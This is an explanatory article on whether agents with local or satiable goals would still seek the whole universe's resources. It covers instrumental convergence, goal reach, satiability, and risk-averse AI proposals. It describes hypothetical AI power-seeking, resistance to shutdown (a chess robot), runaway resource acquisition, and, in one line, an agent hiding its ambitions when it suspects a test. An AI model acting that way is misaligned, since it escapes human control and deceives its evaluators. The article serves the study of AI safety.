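# Universal and Local Goals: Which Agents Would Want the Whole Universe

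## What separates an appetite from a universal goal

A *local goal*, such as hunger, is one whose fulfilment depends only on a limited part of the world, usually near the agent that has it. A *universal goal* covers everything of the relevant kind, wherever it is and whoever has it. An example is the wish for as much happiness as possible, for anyone at all. The difference matters to the theory of agents because a very capable agent with a local goal might take what it needs and stop, while an equally capable agent with a universal goal might keep gathering matter and energy for as long as any remained. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether agents would really behave this way.

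Suppose two agents are equally good at planning years ahead, designing machines and predicting what other people will do. One of them, the eater, wants not to be hungry. The other, the benefactor, wants as much pleasure as possible to exist, anywhere and for anyone. Once the eater finishes a meal, it has no reason to look for food. It is as clever as before but has no use for its abilities until it gets hungry again. If the benefactor makes one person happy for an afternoon, it still has almost as much reason to act as it did before. It can make other people happy, or the same person happy tomorrow, and it sees any sunlight or metal that does not yet serve somebody's pleasure as wasted.

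The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* for the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If he is right, the eater and the benefactor could be equally clever. Nobody could then predict that the eater will become a benefactor just by getting smarter, and any prediction about the two would have to start from what they want.

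### Final goals, instrumental goals and utility

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps with something else. The eater's final goal is to end its hunger, and getting a fishing rod is an instrumental goal. If it could easily get fish without the rod, it would lose interest in the rod.

Hunger exists because it keeps an animal supplied with energy, but the animal need not be eating for that purpose. In *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, Mohan Matthen argues that hunger is an "underived" desire to eat, meaning that it does not come from a further desire, such as the desire to stay in energy balance. On his account, eating is a final goal for the hungry animal.

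An *appetite* here is a drive, like hunger, that works to return one of the agent's own states to a set level and then stops. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin (2014) model the drive as the distance between a state, such as an animal's blood sugar or temperature, and its set level. The reward from a meal is the amount by which it reduces that distance. The same meal is therefore more rewarding to a hungrier animal, and eating past the set level has negative reward.

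A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, so that an agent's choices can be described as seeking the highest expected number. The eater's function might assign 1 to outcomes in which it is full and 0 to those in which it is hungry. The benefactor's might assign each outcome the total hours of pleasure it contains.

Agents rarely know which outcome they will get, but they can compare actions by *expected utility*, the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Carrying an umbrella keeps her dry but encumbered, which she values at 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 to her if it rains and 10 if it does not. Carrying it therefore has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4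 × 10 = 4, so she takes the umbrella. If the three values were instead 4, 2 and 8, she would rank the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Her choice depends on how far apart the values are as well as on their order. Similarly, what an agent does when its goal is almost met depends on how much it values the remaining bit of success compared with what it would have to give up to get it.

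"Utility" here means a measure of preference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, decision theorists today mostly use the word this way, and the preferences need not be selfish. The classical utilitarians, Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, used it for pleasure or happiness. A parent who would die to save a child has a utility function, and so does an agent that cares only about paperclips. The benefactor's utility tracks pleasure because pleasure is what it happens to want.

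The usual argument that capable agents would have a utility function is that inconsistent preferences are wasteful. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro describes someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. That person will drive in circles, burning fuel and time, without ever ending up better off by their own standards. Omohundro thinks self-improving systems would want to remove such weaknesses and, in the limit, would behave as maximisers of expected utility. Bostrom is more guarded about a related argument, that a clever bookmaker could exploit an agent with inconsistent beliefs. He argues that an agent that never expects to meet such a bookmaker loses little by leaving some of the inconsistencies alone. Neither argument limits what an agent may want. An eater's preferences can be as consistent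 as a benefactor's, so consistency alone will not turn an eater into a benefactor.

### Instrumental convergence

*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies. His example is a robot that cares only about chess. It would resist being switched off, because it could then play no more chess, and it would seek matter and free energy, because these help with almost any goal. Bostrom named the thesis and worded it more carefully. He argued that some things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents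 are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", a word that invites confusion with appetites such as hunger. Bostrom objects that it suggests a felt urge, which willpower might sometimes resist. He points out that nobody has a "drive" to file a tax return, although most people in modern societies have good instrumental reason to file one. An appetite builds up and then goes away once the agent has relieved it, whereas an instrumental goal does neither and lasts exactly as long as the thing sought remains useful, whether that is five minutes or forever.

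Omohundro later reduced each drive to a single sentence in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), a post on his site Self-Aware Systems. The sentence about resources has two conditions: if your goal is to play good chess, *and* more resources help you play better, then you should try to get more. Much of the disagreement about small goals is over the second condition, whether more resources would keep helping. It seems to hold for chess, since more computing power would probably always improve the play a little. It is much less obvious that another wheat field would help an eater with a full stomach.

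### Four differences in one contrast

The eater and the benefactor differ in more than one way, and an argument that works for one difference may fail for the others.

**Reach.** The *reach* of a goal is how much of the world, in space and time, the goal depends on. *Locality of goals* (2020) describes it in terms of how far from a system one would have to look to check whether the system had met its goal, though this is harder to turn into a definition than it sounds. If the goal is for a sensor to show the number 23, looking at the sensor is enough. If the goal is to keep a room at 23 °C, one has to look around the room. If the goal is that nobody in the world should die of cancer, one has to look at every hospital on Earth and many other places. Reach in this sense applies only to an agent's ends, so someone who cares only about the warmth of one room may still take a keen interest in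 a gas field a thousand miles away that supplies its heating.

**One difference is whether the agent can satisfy the goal.** A goal is *satiable* if, past some finite amount, more resources do nothing to further it, and *insatiable* if more resources always further it, even slightly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use oxygen as an example in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but will then breathe normally, think about something else, and probably not start stockpiling oxygen canisters. They contrast this with the wish to make the world better, which a person could keep acting on for a very long time.

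A goal can have diminishing returns and still be insatiable. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that money is worth less to people the more of it they have, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats his illustration: a rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000, and a pauper cannot. The average payout is 10,000 ducats, which is more than the ticket's price, but the pauper's first 9,000 ducats matter far more to him than the next 11,000 would. The rich man still wants more money, though. A goal's value can even have a ceiling that the agent approaches but never reaches, and the goal is still insatiable because there is always a bit more to gain. An appetite, by contrast, can be fully satisfied. *Satisfied, Not Solving*, a 2026 paper on artificial agents that earn reward by relieving simulated needs, says that an agent cannot collect more relief than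 the deficit it started with.

**Whose states count.** The eater's goal has the word "me" in it, so it is no less fulfilled if the eater's neighbour is starving. A goal stated in terms of "me", "here" or "now" is a *self-referring* goal (philosophers say "indexical" or "agent-relative"). The benefactor's goal has no such word, so an hour of a stranger's pleasure counts for as much as an hour of its own. What an agent is trying to bring about does not always reveal whose states count. Jacob Barrett, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, gives the example of a parent who wants their child to win an award, which may be for the child's sake or for their own. Two such parents could behave identically for years and act differently only when the award started to make the child miserable. In some goals, nobody's states count. The paperclip maximiser, a stock character in this literature, wants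 as many paperclips as possible to exist anywhere, and it does not care whether anyone owns or enjoys them.

Goals differ in how long they last. In *Agent Design Space*, David Poole and Alan Mackworth draw the textbook distinction between an achievement goal, which has to be true in some final state (Sam has his coffee), and a maintenance goal, which has to stay true. *Locality of goals* adds a complication. The goal of eating one ice cream ends when the ice cream is eaten, while the goal of lasting world peace never ends. But an agent could also want, for every hour there will ever be, to eat an ice cream within four hours of it. Checking any one hour means looking only a few hours either way, yet the goal itself never ends.

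The eater's goal of not being hungry is ambiguous. It could mean not being hungry now, which one meal achieves, or never being hungry again, which gives the eater reason to store food and perhaps to worry about who else can get at it. Real appetites fall somewhere in between. Keramati and Gutkin note that animals eat and drink before any shortage shows up in the body. They also discuss an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same warning cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because their bodies were correcting in advance for the expected drop. An appetite can therefore involve looking ahead by an hour or two, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the animals were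 preparing for next year.

The four differences come apart once one looks beyond the eater and the benefactor:

| Goal | Reach | Can the agent fill it? | Whose states count | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to be hungry now | The agent's body | Yes | The agent's | Until the meal |
| As much pleasure as possible, anywhere | Everywhere | No | Everyone's | Without end |
| As much pleasure as possible for me | The agent itself | No | The agent's | As long as the agent does |
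| No death from cancer anywhere | Wherever there are people | Yes, at zero deaths | Everyone's | Without end |
| This room at 23 °C | One room | Yes | Nobody's | Without end |
| As many paperclips as possible | Everywhere | No | Nobody's | Without end |

The agent that wants boundless pleasure for itself is as self-centred as the eater and as hard to satisfy as the benefactor. Ending cancer deaths is about as wide and generous as human goals get, yet it can be completed, although someone would then have to prevent new deaths. "Small" and "large" are therefore poor labels for goals unless one specifies in which respect.

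Writers on the subject do not always say what separates an appetite from a universal goal. Bostrom gives three examples of simple goals an artificial mind might have, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the decimals of pi indefinitely, and maximising the number of paperclips. Boracay is one island with a finite amount of sand, whereas pi has no last digit and the paperclips could be anywhere. Yet he warns that an agent with any of these goals would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources. If he is right, a goal's reach and satiability matter much less than they appear to, but if he is wrong about the sand, at least one of them matters a great deal.

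People disagree about which of these differences, if any, determines whether an agent would compete for everything it could reach. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a sufficiently capable agent with almost any set of final goals would prefer to have all the resources there are. The opposing view is that goals can stay small, so even an arbitrarily capable agent could want nothing from the rest of the universe.

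## How the reach of a goal might be defined

The reach of a goal can be defined as a distance. In *Locality of goals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adamShimi suggests finding the smallest ball around the agent that contains everything one would have to inspect to tell whether the agent has met its goal. The reach of the goal is then the radius of that ball. The goal of having a sensor show 23 needs a ball only a few centimetres wide, while the goal of ending cancer deaths needs one that contains the Earth. The post calls the inverse of this radius "locality", so a goal with a small ball has high locality.

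The ball can also extend through time. adamShimi imagines a series of robots. The first just twitches, the second wants to twitch as much as possible in the next second, the third in the next two seconds, and so on up to a robot that wants to twitch as much as possible for the rest of time. Someone watching them for one second might not be able to tell them apart, but only the last robot has a reason to care where its electricity will come from in fifty years.

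### The thermostat, and four places a goal can sit

The sensor example comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's discussion of thermostats. Dennett points out that a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, even though people might say it "wants" the room to be warm. If someone connected the same mechanism to other devices, it would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. adamShimi concludes that the thermostat's goal concerns only the state of its sensor. If engineers added a camera, a GPS receiver and enough reasoning ability to work out the room's real temperature, the device would detect being moved to a train, and Dennett would be more willing to credit it with beliefs about heat and about this particular room. The goal's reach would have grown from centimetres to metres with the temperature setting unchanged.

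adamShimi combines this with a classification that the AI researcher Evan Hubinger suggested to him in conversation. Draw a boundary around the agent, crossed only by its inputs and outputs. Its goal can then depend on any of four things:

- the environment, as most human goals do;
- the input, as with the simple thermostat;
- the output, as with the robot that just twitches and does not even try to keep twitching;
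- the internals, as with a very depressed person who wants only to feel good.

Many goals mix these categories, and how we classify them can matter a lot. For example, if an eater wants only to stop feeling hungry, its goal is about its internal state, and a pill that suppressed the feeling would work as well as a meal. The pill would not work for an eater that wants to be properly fed.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the post for a newsletter, writes that an agent with an extremely local goal is likely to "wirehead", which means tampering with its own sensors or reward signal instead of changing the world. An agent with an extremely non-local goal is more likely to seek resources. Shah and adamShimi give much the same device goals of different reach. Shah's example is a device that "wants" to regulate the temperature of its room, whereas adamShimi places the simple thermostat's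 goal in its sensor.

### Moved rooms, false memories and distant vases

The ball is easy to picture but hard to turn into a definition. Joe Collman raises several difficulties in a comment under *Locality of goals*.

One difficulty in defining a goal's reach is that rooms can move. The goal of keeping this room above 23 °C looks local, but someone could take the room to the other side of the continent, or cut it into four and put each piece in a different galaxy. The agent would then have to look much further to check on it. There is usually no limit to how far it might have to look, so if reach means the worst-case distance, almost every goal about the environment has infinite reach. Reach would then only distinguish goals that concern something outside the agent from goals that don't. Reach could instead mean the distance in the actual world, which gives sensible answers for rooms because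 they rarely move, but it would then depend on the agent's circumstances as well as its goal.

Certainty is another problem. Collman says that he can never be sure he has eaten an ice cream, because a magician or a virtual-reality machine might have fooled him. If an agent has to be certain that it has met its goal, no ball is big enough. He suggests choosing a probability p and asking how far the agent would have to look to be more than p confident. A goal then has a radius for each value of p. A glance at a thermometer might make the agent 90% confident that the room is at 23 °C, but to be 99.99% confident it might need a second thermometer and evidence that nobody has tampered with either. Collman thinks the relevant safety question is how much certainty the agent will seek.

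Relaxing the standard of certainty causes the opposite problem, because an agent can then check most goals by consulting its own memory. An agent that wants nobody to die of cancer cannot watch every hospital at once, so it has to rely on records. It may check only its own memory chips even though it cares about the whole planet.

The problem with memory arises because the definition equates what a goal depends on with what someone would examine to check it. One could instead say that a goal reaches a place if some change there, with everything else held fixed, would alter the agent's utility. An unrecorded cancer death in Lima would then count against the cancer goal, but a mistaken record of a death would not. This definition also avoids the problem of certainty, since it concerns facts rather than evidence. But applying it requires knowing exactly what the utility function is, including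 whether the agent cares about deaths or only about records of them, and this is often uncertain.

Collman's remaining objection is that an agent that cares only about one vase on the far side of the galaxy needs as big a ball as an agent that cares about everything in between. adamShimi offers an alternative definition in which the ball can be centred anywhere, and reach is the distance to its centre plus its radius. This does not help with the vase, because in ordinary space it always gives the same answer as the original definition. A ball of radius *s* whose centre is a distance *d* away fits inside a ball of radius *d* + *s* around the agent.

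Collman would rather measure the size of the region that matters. He suggests covering it with balls of radius at least *k* and adding up the radii. The distant vase then scores *k*, two vases in different galaxies score 2*k*, and a galaxy like the Milky Way scores about 50,000 light years. Replying to another commenter, adamShimi similarly notes that researchers in distributed computing sometimes measure how much of a network one has to look at to solve a problem, as well as how far away.

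Region size is closer than distance to what people usually mean by a small goal, but it is still a poor guide to how much an agent would take. Someone who wants one vase to survive forever might want guards, a vault and control over any asteroid that could come near it. The agent that wants boundless pleasure for itself cares about a region no bigger than its own body, but it might want the resources of every star.

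### Reach as demand for resources

A different approach defines a goal's reach by how much the agent could use. Richard Ngo uses a similar idea in *AGI safety from first principles*, where he restricts a worry about power-seeking to agents whose final goals are "large-scale enough" to benefit from instrumental goals.

To make this precise, let V(r) be the best expected utility the agent can achieve with resources r. To find V(r), one would list every plan the agent could carry out with those resources, calculate the expected utility of each and take the highest. V never falls as r increases, provided the agent can leave anything it does not need unused at no cost. But it can rise in very different ways. Here are three agents, with resources and utility in arbitrary units:

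| Resources r | Linear agent: V = r | Tapering agent: V = 1 − e^(−r) | Flat agent: V = r up to 1, then stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.632 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.950 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.99995 | 1 |
| 11 | 11 | 0.99998 | 1 |

Only the flat agent has a satiable goal, since the tapering agent always has a little more to gain.

Suppose each agent has 10 units and someone offers it an eleventh for free. The linear agent gains 1 by accepting. The tapering agent gains only about 0.00003, but any gain is enough for it to accept too. The flat agent neither gains nor loses by accepting, so its choice depends on how it breaks ties.

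Now suppose that collecting the eleventh unit takes some effort, which each agent counts as a loss of 0.001. The linear agent still wants the unit, but the tapering agent does not, because it would gain much less than 0.001 from it. The flat agent does not want it either.

The agents divide in the same way over gambles. Suppose each agent has 3 units and can stake them all on a coin toss, ending with 1,000 units if it wins and nothing if it loses. For the linear agent, the bet is worth 500 and keeping the 3 units is worth 3, so it bets. For the tapering agent, the bet is worth about 0.5 and keeping the 3 units is worth 0.95, so it refuses. Even if the prize were the whole universe, it would bet only if its chance of winning were above 95%. The flat agent also refuses, since it already has everything it wants. So the tapering agent behaves like the linear agent when it can gain resources without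 giving anything up, and like the flat agent when gaining them requires a large sacrifice or risk.

The research organisation Forethought argues in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) that developers should train AI systems to value resources roughly according to the tapering curve. It measures wealth w in dollars and uses the function 1 − e^(−αw), where a larger α means stronger aversion to risk. If α is 0.01, the system values $40 at about 0.33 and an even chance of $100 at about 0.32, so it takes the $40. A system with linear utility would take the gamble, because its average payout is $50. Forethought accepts that risk-averse systems would still prefer more resources, other things being equal, and that systems without this preference might be safer. But it thinks developers would struggle to train the preference away, because resources help with almost any goal.

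A ceiling on the utility function does not guarantee that V(r) will become flat, because V measures *expected* utility. *Task (AI goal)*, an article in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, illustrates this with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broomstick to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick's utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock and 0 otherwise. The goal concerns one cauldron and a limited period, and utility cannot exceed 1. But the broomstick can never be certain that the cauldron is full, since its cameras or memory might be faulty. Another bucket of water raises the probability very slightly, so a broomstick that maximises expected utility will keep fetching water until it has flooded the workshop.

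Arbital therefore defines a limited goal, or "task", by its effort as well as its extent. An agent must be able to achieve a task as fully as possible by acting on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. The cauldron goal meets this standard if the broomstick accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron, because it can then find such a plan, carry it out and stop. This rule removes the broomstick's reason to keep doing more, but Arbital adds that the broomstick might still flood the workshop, since flooding also has at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron.

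So V(r) depends on the agent's rule for choosing as well as on its utility function. A maximiser and an agent that settles for "good enough" can have identical utility functions and still demand very different amounts.

### Wide goals that an agent could satisfy

The distance and demand definitions sort goals differently, as four examples show:

| | Satiable | Insatiable |
|---|---|---|
| **Reaches only the agent** | No hunger for me | The most pleasure for me |
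| **Reaches everywhere** | No suffering anywhere | The most happiness anywhere |

This table assumes that the agent can become sure enough that it has succeeded. If it can't, the satiable goals could belong in the other column because of the broomstick's problem.

The goal of no suffering anywhere is the least intuitive of the four. It is as universal as the benefactor's goal, since pain in a distant galaxy matters as much as pain next door, but it has a limit because suffering cannot fall below zero. An agent with this goal would have no use for a lifeless galaxy as raw material, though it might still want to watch over the galaxy in case creatures that could suffer evolved there or arrived from elsewhere. Its V(r) would rise until it had enough resources to prevent suffering everywhere it could reach, and would then stay flat. In practice, the agent might want control everywhere without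 wanting endless resources. The resources needed for that control are hard to estimate, since a few probes per galaxy might be enough or it might take an army.

Such an agent is satiable and would not consume a neighbour's star to build something. It might still try to control the neighbour, though, because independent creatures can suffer or cause suffering.

The exact definition of utility matters too. Most people would describe both of the following agents as wanting no suffering anywhere. The first has a utility of 1 if there is no suffering at all and 0 if there is any. If some suffering is impossible for it to prevent, V(r) is zero whatever resources it has, so it has no reason to act. The second loses one unit of utility for every hour of suffering, so it has reason to prevent as many hours as it can, even if it can never prevent them all.

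Average utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being, is another universal goal that need not call for endless expansion. Suppose there are 1,000 people, each with a well-being of 8, and an agent could fill a new galaxy with a million more. If the newcomers also have a well-being of 8, the total rises from 8,000 to over eight million but the average stays the same. If they have a well-being of 7, the total still rises to over seven million but the average falls. The benefactor, who cares about the total, would fill the galaxy in either case. An agent that cared about the average would have no reason to fill it in the first case and good reason not to in the second.

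The agent might still want the galaxy's energy to make the original 1,000 people happier. Its goal is satiable only if there is a limit to how happy one person can be and finite resources are enough to reach it. But the goal's reach is universal either way, since an unhappy population lowers average happiness even if it lives in an undiscovered galaxy.

### What behaviour leaves open

All of this assumes that the agent has a definite goal and that the only problem is measuring it. Anyone studying a real agent has to infer its goal from its behaviour or its internal workings, and a sceptic can argue that neither is enough to determine how far the goal reaches.

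A cleaning robot that can affect only one house might want that house to be tidy, or it might want every house in the world to be tidy. In the second case, its utility is the tidiness of its own house plus the tidiness of all the others. The robot can't change the tidiness of the other houses, and adding the same amount to the utility of every option doesn't change which option is best. The robot will therefore make the same choices with either goal as long as it can affect only one house, so an observer can't tell from its behavior which goal it has.

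Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue more generally that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They start from a definition by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimising for that goal. In the standard example, a mouse in a maze scores high for cheese-seeking if it always takes the best route to the cheese, and low if it wanders at random.

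Rajcic and Søgaard then remove the cheese. No route is now better than any other, so a mouse that badly wants cheese looks just like one wandering about. They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, so random movement counts as a perfect strategy for reaching the black hole. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that their measure is zero for any goal the agent cannot affect. That seems sensible as a measure of what the mouse is doing, but it means that a wish about distant galaxies will not show up in the behaviour of an agent that cannot influence them.

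Granularity, as Rajcic and Søgaard call it, is the problem that bears most directly on reach. A mouse that runs straight to the cheese might want this piece or any piece, and it might want to eat it now or be content to claim it and eat it later. It might only want to stop being hungry. One can add another condition to any description of a goal and ask whether the agent cares about that too. "Cheese", "cheese here" and "cheese here and now" differ in reach, but a single run through the maze is consistent with all of them.

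In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera propose a way to detect goal-directedness inside the agent. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, the method trains a classifier to recognise goal-directedness from a neural network's activations, the values the network computes as it runs. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals leave a consistent internal signature, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. With enough examples to judge, both simple and more complex classifiers did no better than chance.

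This experiment is fairly weak evidence for such a general claim because it used toy networks and raw weights, and did not test the activations that Xu and Rivera's method uses. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their choice of classifiers might explain the failure. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* is more optimistic and proposes that researchers intervene on a system to test whether some mechanism inside it stores a goal.

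### Anything can maximise something

Another difficulty is purely logical. For any agent, one can define a utility function that gives 1 to the exact sequence of movements the agent has made and 0 to any other. The agent has maximised this function perfectly, just as a stone maximises a function that gives 1 for lying still. Because the function depends only on the agent's output, its reach is about as small as possible. One could therefore describe the benefactor's whole career, including every hospital it built, as the pursuit of a goal that extends no further than its own body.

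The obvious reply is that such a function is useless for prediction, because it can be written down only after the agent has acted. If we instead suppose that the benefactor wants people to be happy, we can infer that it will probably build a hospital in the next town. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that attributing goals can be useful in this way. Following Dennett, they hold that several descriptions can be equally good in different contexts, so a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a model fits a system and does not reveal a property of the system itself. They are still open to using such measures as practical tools, so long as researchers make the assumptions explicit.

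That conclusion is more modest than the paper's title suggests, and it leaves room for useful claims about reach. The choice between two descriptions of an agent seems to matter only if they predict different behavior in some situation the agent could face. What the agent would do in that situation is then a reason to prefer one of them. The two cleaning robots, for example, would behave differently as soon as someone opened the front door.

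The sceptic also objects to measuring reach by V(r) because demand for resources depends on the agent's technology. Forethought considers an AI system that wants paperclips and can always turn one more unit of resources into one more paperclip. If its utility rises in proportion to the number of paperclips, it also rises in proportion to resources. But suppose the easily obtained iron runs out and each new paperclip takes more resources than the last. V(r) will start to level off, although the system's goal hasn't changed. Similarly, a benefactor that doesn't know how to turn starlight into happiness has no use for another star, so its V(r) might be flat even though its goal covers the universe.

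Threats can have the opposite effect. In a peaceful country the eater's V(r) might level off once it had a full larder. If thieves moved in nearby, the eater would gain from locks, and perhaps from guards and an alliance with its neighbours. Its goal would still be about its own stomach, though someone who looked only at its spending might conclude that it had become ambitious.

### The offer of a free galaxy

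One way to deal with these objections is to specify the circumstances. Suppose someone offers an agent a galaxy. The agent gives up nothing by accepting, it has the technology to use every star in the galaxy, and nobody threatens anything it already has. What would the agent do with the galaxy?

The question holds technology and threats fixed, so differences in the answers should come from the agents themselves. It also assumes that the cleaning robot's front door is open. Anyone who wants to redescribe the agent as maximising its own movements has to predict those movements in advance.

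Accepting the galaxy shows little, because the linear and tapering agents would both accept and the flat agent might accept out of indifference. We would have to see whether the agent used the galaxy, and then how much effort or risk it would take on to get another. A cautious eater might also keep the galaxy as insurance against future hunger. The offer rules out this motive only if the eater believes itself safe, and the broomstick's doubts about its own cameras suggest that no assurance could remove all doubt.

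The offer also tests satiability better than it tests reach. The agent that wants the most pleasure for itself and the benefactor that wants the most happiness for everyone would both use every star. To tell them apart, one could offer a button that makes strangers happy in a galaxy that the agent will never visit and that can never affect it. The benefactor would give something up to press it, but the agent that cares only about its own pleasure would not, nor would the eater. The agent that wants no suffering anywhere might leave an empty galaxy alone but would give something up to end suffering in an inhabited one. Together, the galaxy and the buttons distinguish all four goals in the two-by-two table.

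Researchers can't give away a galaxy, so they have to make smaller offers or ask hypothetical questions, and small offers can mislead. In one of Forethought's examples, α is 0.000001, and the system would prefer a 51% chance of about $4 million to a 50% chance of the whole universe. An experimenter who never offered more than $1,000 would see very little sign of this, because the system's preferences look nearly linear when the amounts are small. For example, it is almost indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing.

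A real system's attitude to risk can also change with the stakes. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) presented language models with gambles with average payouts from $10 to $10 million. At the lowest stakes, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 had a risk premium of about 5%, meaning roughly that they would give up 5% of a gamble's average payout to avoid the risk. At $10 million, their premium was about 15%. GPT 5.6 Sol went from risk-neutral to a premium of about 8%, while two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to neutral throughout. The researchers do not know why the larger models changed, though they suggest that the models may be imitating human attitudes in their training data. Preferences over sums of money in a test are quite different from a final goal, but the results show that a model's answer about a small sum may not carry over to a large one.

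Forethought suggests training systems on gambles with prizes below $1,000, then testing them on prizes of up to $100,000. Early experiments by its authors and others found that risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. These high-stakes gambles were presumably hypothetical, since nobody could have offered such sums. An agent that wanted a galaxy might also turn down such a gamble to seem harmless if it suspected a test.

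Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe agents in realistic simulations, without assuming that they have goals. They cite research suggesting that mouse brains track progress through a task and need not represent the goal itself. If some agents work like this, there may be no fact about what they would do with a galaxy until they had one, and what they did then might depend on how they were offered it.

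For many agents, though, a rough answer would be enough. Most of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions about the mouse concern fine details, such as whether it would accept cream cheese. To know whether the mouse would compete for the universe, we only need to know whether it would have any use for other galaxies after it had eaten.

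## The view that almost any goal ends up wanting everything

Bostrom argues that a superintelligence (an agent far more capable than any human) could use far more resources than it needs to run its own mind, because the usefulness of resources depends on technology. A medieval farmer could do very little with a mountain of sand, but an agent with mature technology could make computers out of it and then think faster, keep backups of itself or design better defences. So such an agent might have a use for another galaxy, even though a mouse that has just eaten seems to have none. Bostrom observes that people gather far more than they need to stay alive, and that much of this is about status, mates and influence. A superintelligence with nobody to impress may lack those motives, but it would still have other uses for resources.

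Technology would also make resources easier to obtain. Bostrom's example is a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that repairs itself and builds copies of itself. The agent needs only one successful launch, and the probe's descendants gradually settle a large part of the observable universe, assuming nobody else lives there. An agent could therefore have reason to launch a probe even if it had little use for what the probe would find. Suppose it values a galaxy at a billionth of a meal. It would make almost no effort to get one galaxy, but a probe that won it a billion of them would be worth as much to it as a meal, if their values add up.

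Bostrom makes this claim about a "singleton", an agent with no serious rivals. He accepts that expansion might not be worth the resources for an agent that lacked the technology to do it efficiently, and that a latecomer might find that competitors had already taken everything within reach.

### Goals that look finite

Bostrom applies the argument even to an agent whose only final goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep running tests to check that they meet the specification. Each batch of tests helps less than the one before, but an agent that maximises expected utility will continue as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom raises the number to a million and notes that the agent could never completely rule out that it had hallucinated the paperclips.

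Bostrom notes that, in formal models, information that will never affect a decision is worth nothing, so more tests help only if they could change what the agent does. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that one of its paperclips is bent. A perfect test is worth 0.01 to the agent, because it would let the agent replace a bent paperclip and so raise its chance of success from 99% to 100%. A real test has blind spots that repeating it would not remove. The agent could therefore want a great deal of machinery to check a small number of paperclips, starting with a different instrument, then something to check that instrument, then perhaps a larger computer to look for errors in its own reasoning.

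*Superintelligence* also describes an agent that converts the solar system into computers to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had suggested a similar example. Bostrom calls this kind of failure "infrastructure profusion". John Danaher's summary for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, lists it as one of the book's three types of malignant failure.

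An agent that wants to prove the conjecture has a stronger reason to seek resources than one that wants paperclips, because it needs them before it succeeds. Nobody knows how much computation a proof would take. If the agent has a 60% chance of finding one with the Earth's computers and a 70% chance with the solar system's, the extra computers are worth 0.1 to it, ten times as much as the perfect paperclip test. Its demand might fall sharply once it had a proof, since a computer can check a formal proof line by line, although some doubt about the computer would remain.

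These examples leave open whether a more carefully worded finite request could avoid the problem. *Superintelligence 12*, an instalment of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, suggests researching how to ask for ten paperclips without also asking for the universe to be used to make success slightly more likely.

### One insatiable wish among many appetites

Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff assembled the online supplement to their book, *If Anyone Builds It*. In the supplement, they discuss whether an AI could be satisfied, starting from the observation that most agents want more than one thing. The diver who stops worrying about oxygen may also want to improve the world, and the two preferences together are insatiable. If V(r) is the best expected utility an agent can achieve with resources r, adding a flat V(r) curve to a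 rising one gives a rising curve.

They expect an AI to have many messy goals, which makes it more likely that at least one is insatiable. If an agent had 50 independent goals and each had a 5% chance of being insatiable, the chance that at least one was would be about 92%. But goals that came from the same process might be either all satiable or all insatiable, in which case the chance would still be 5%.

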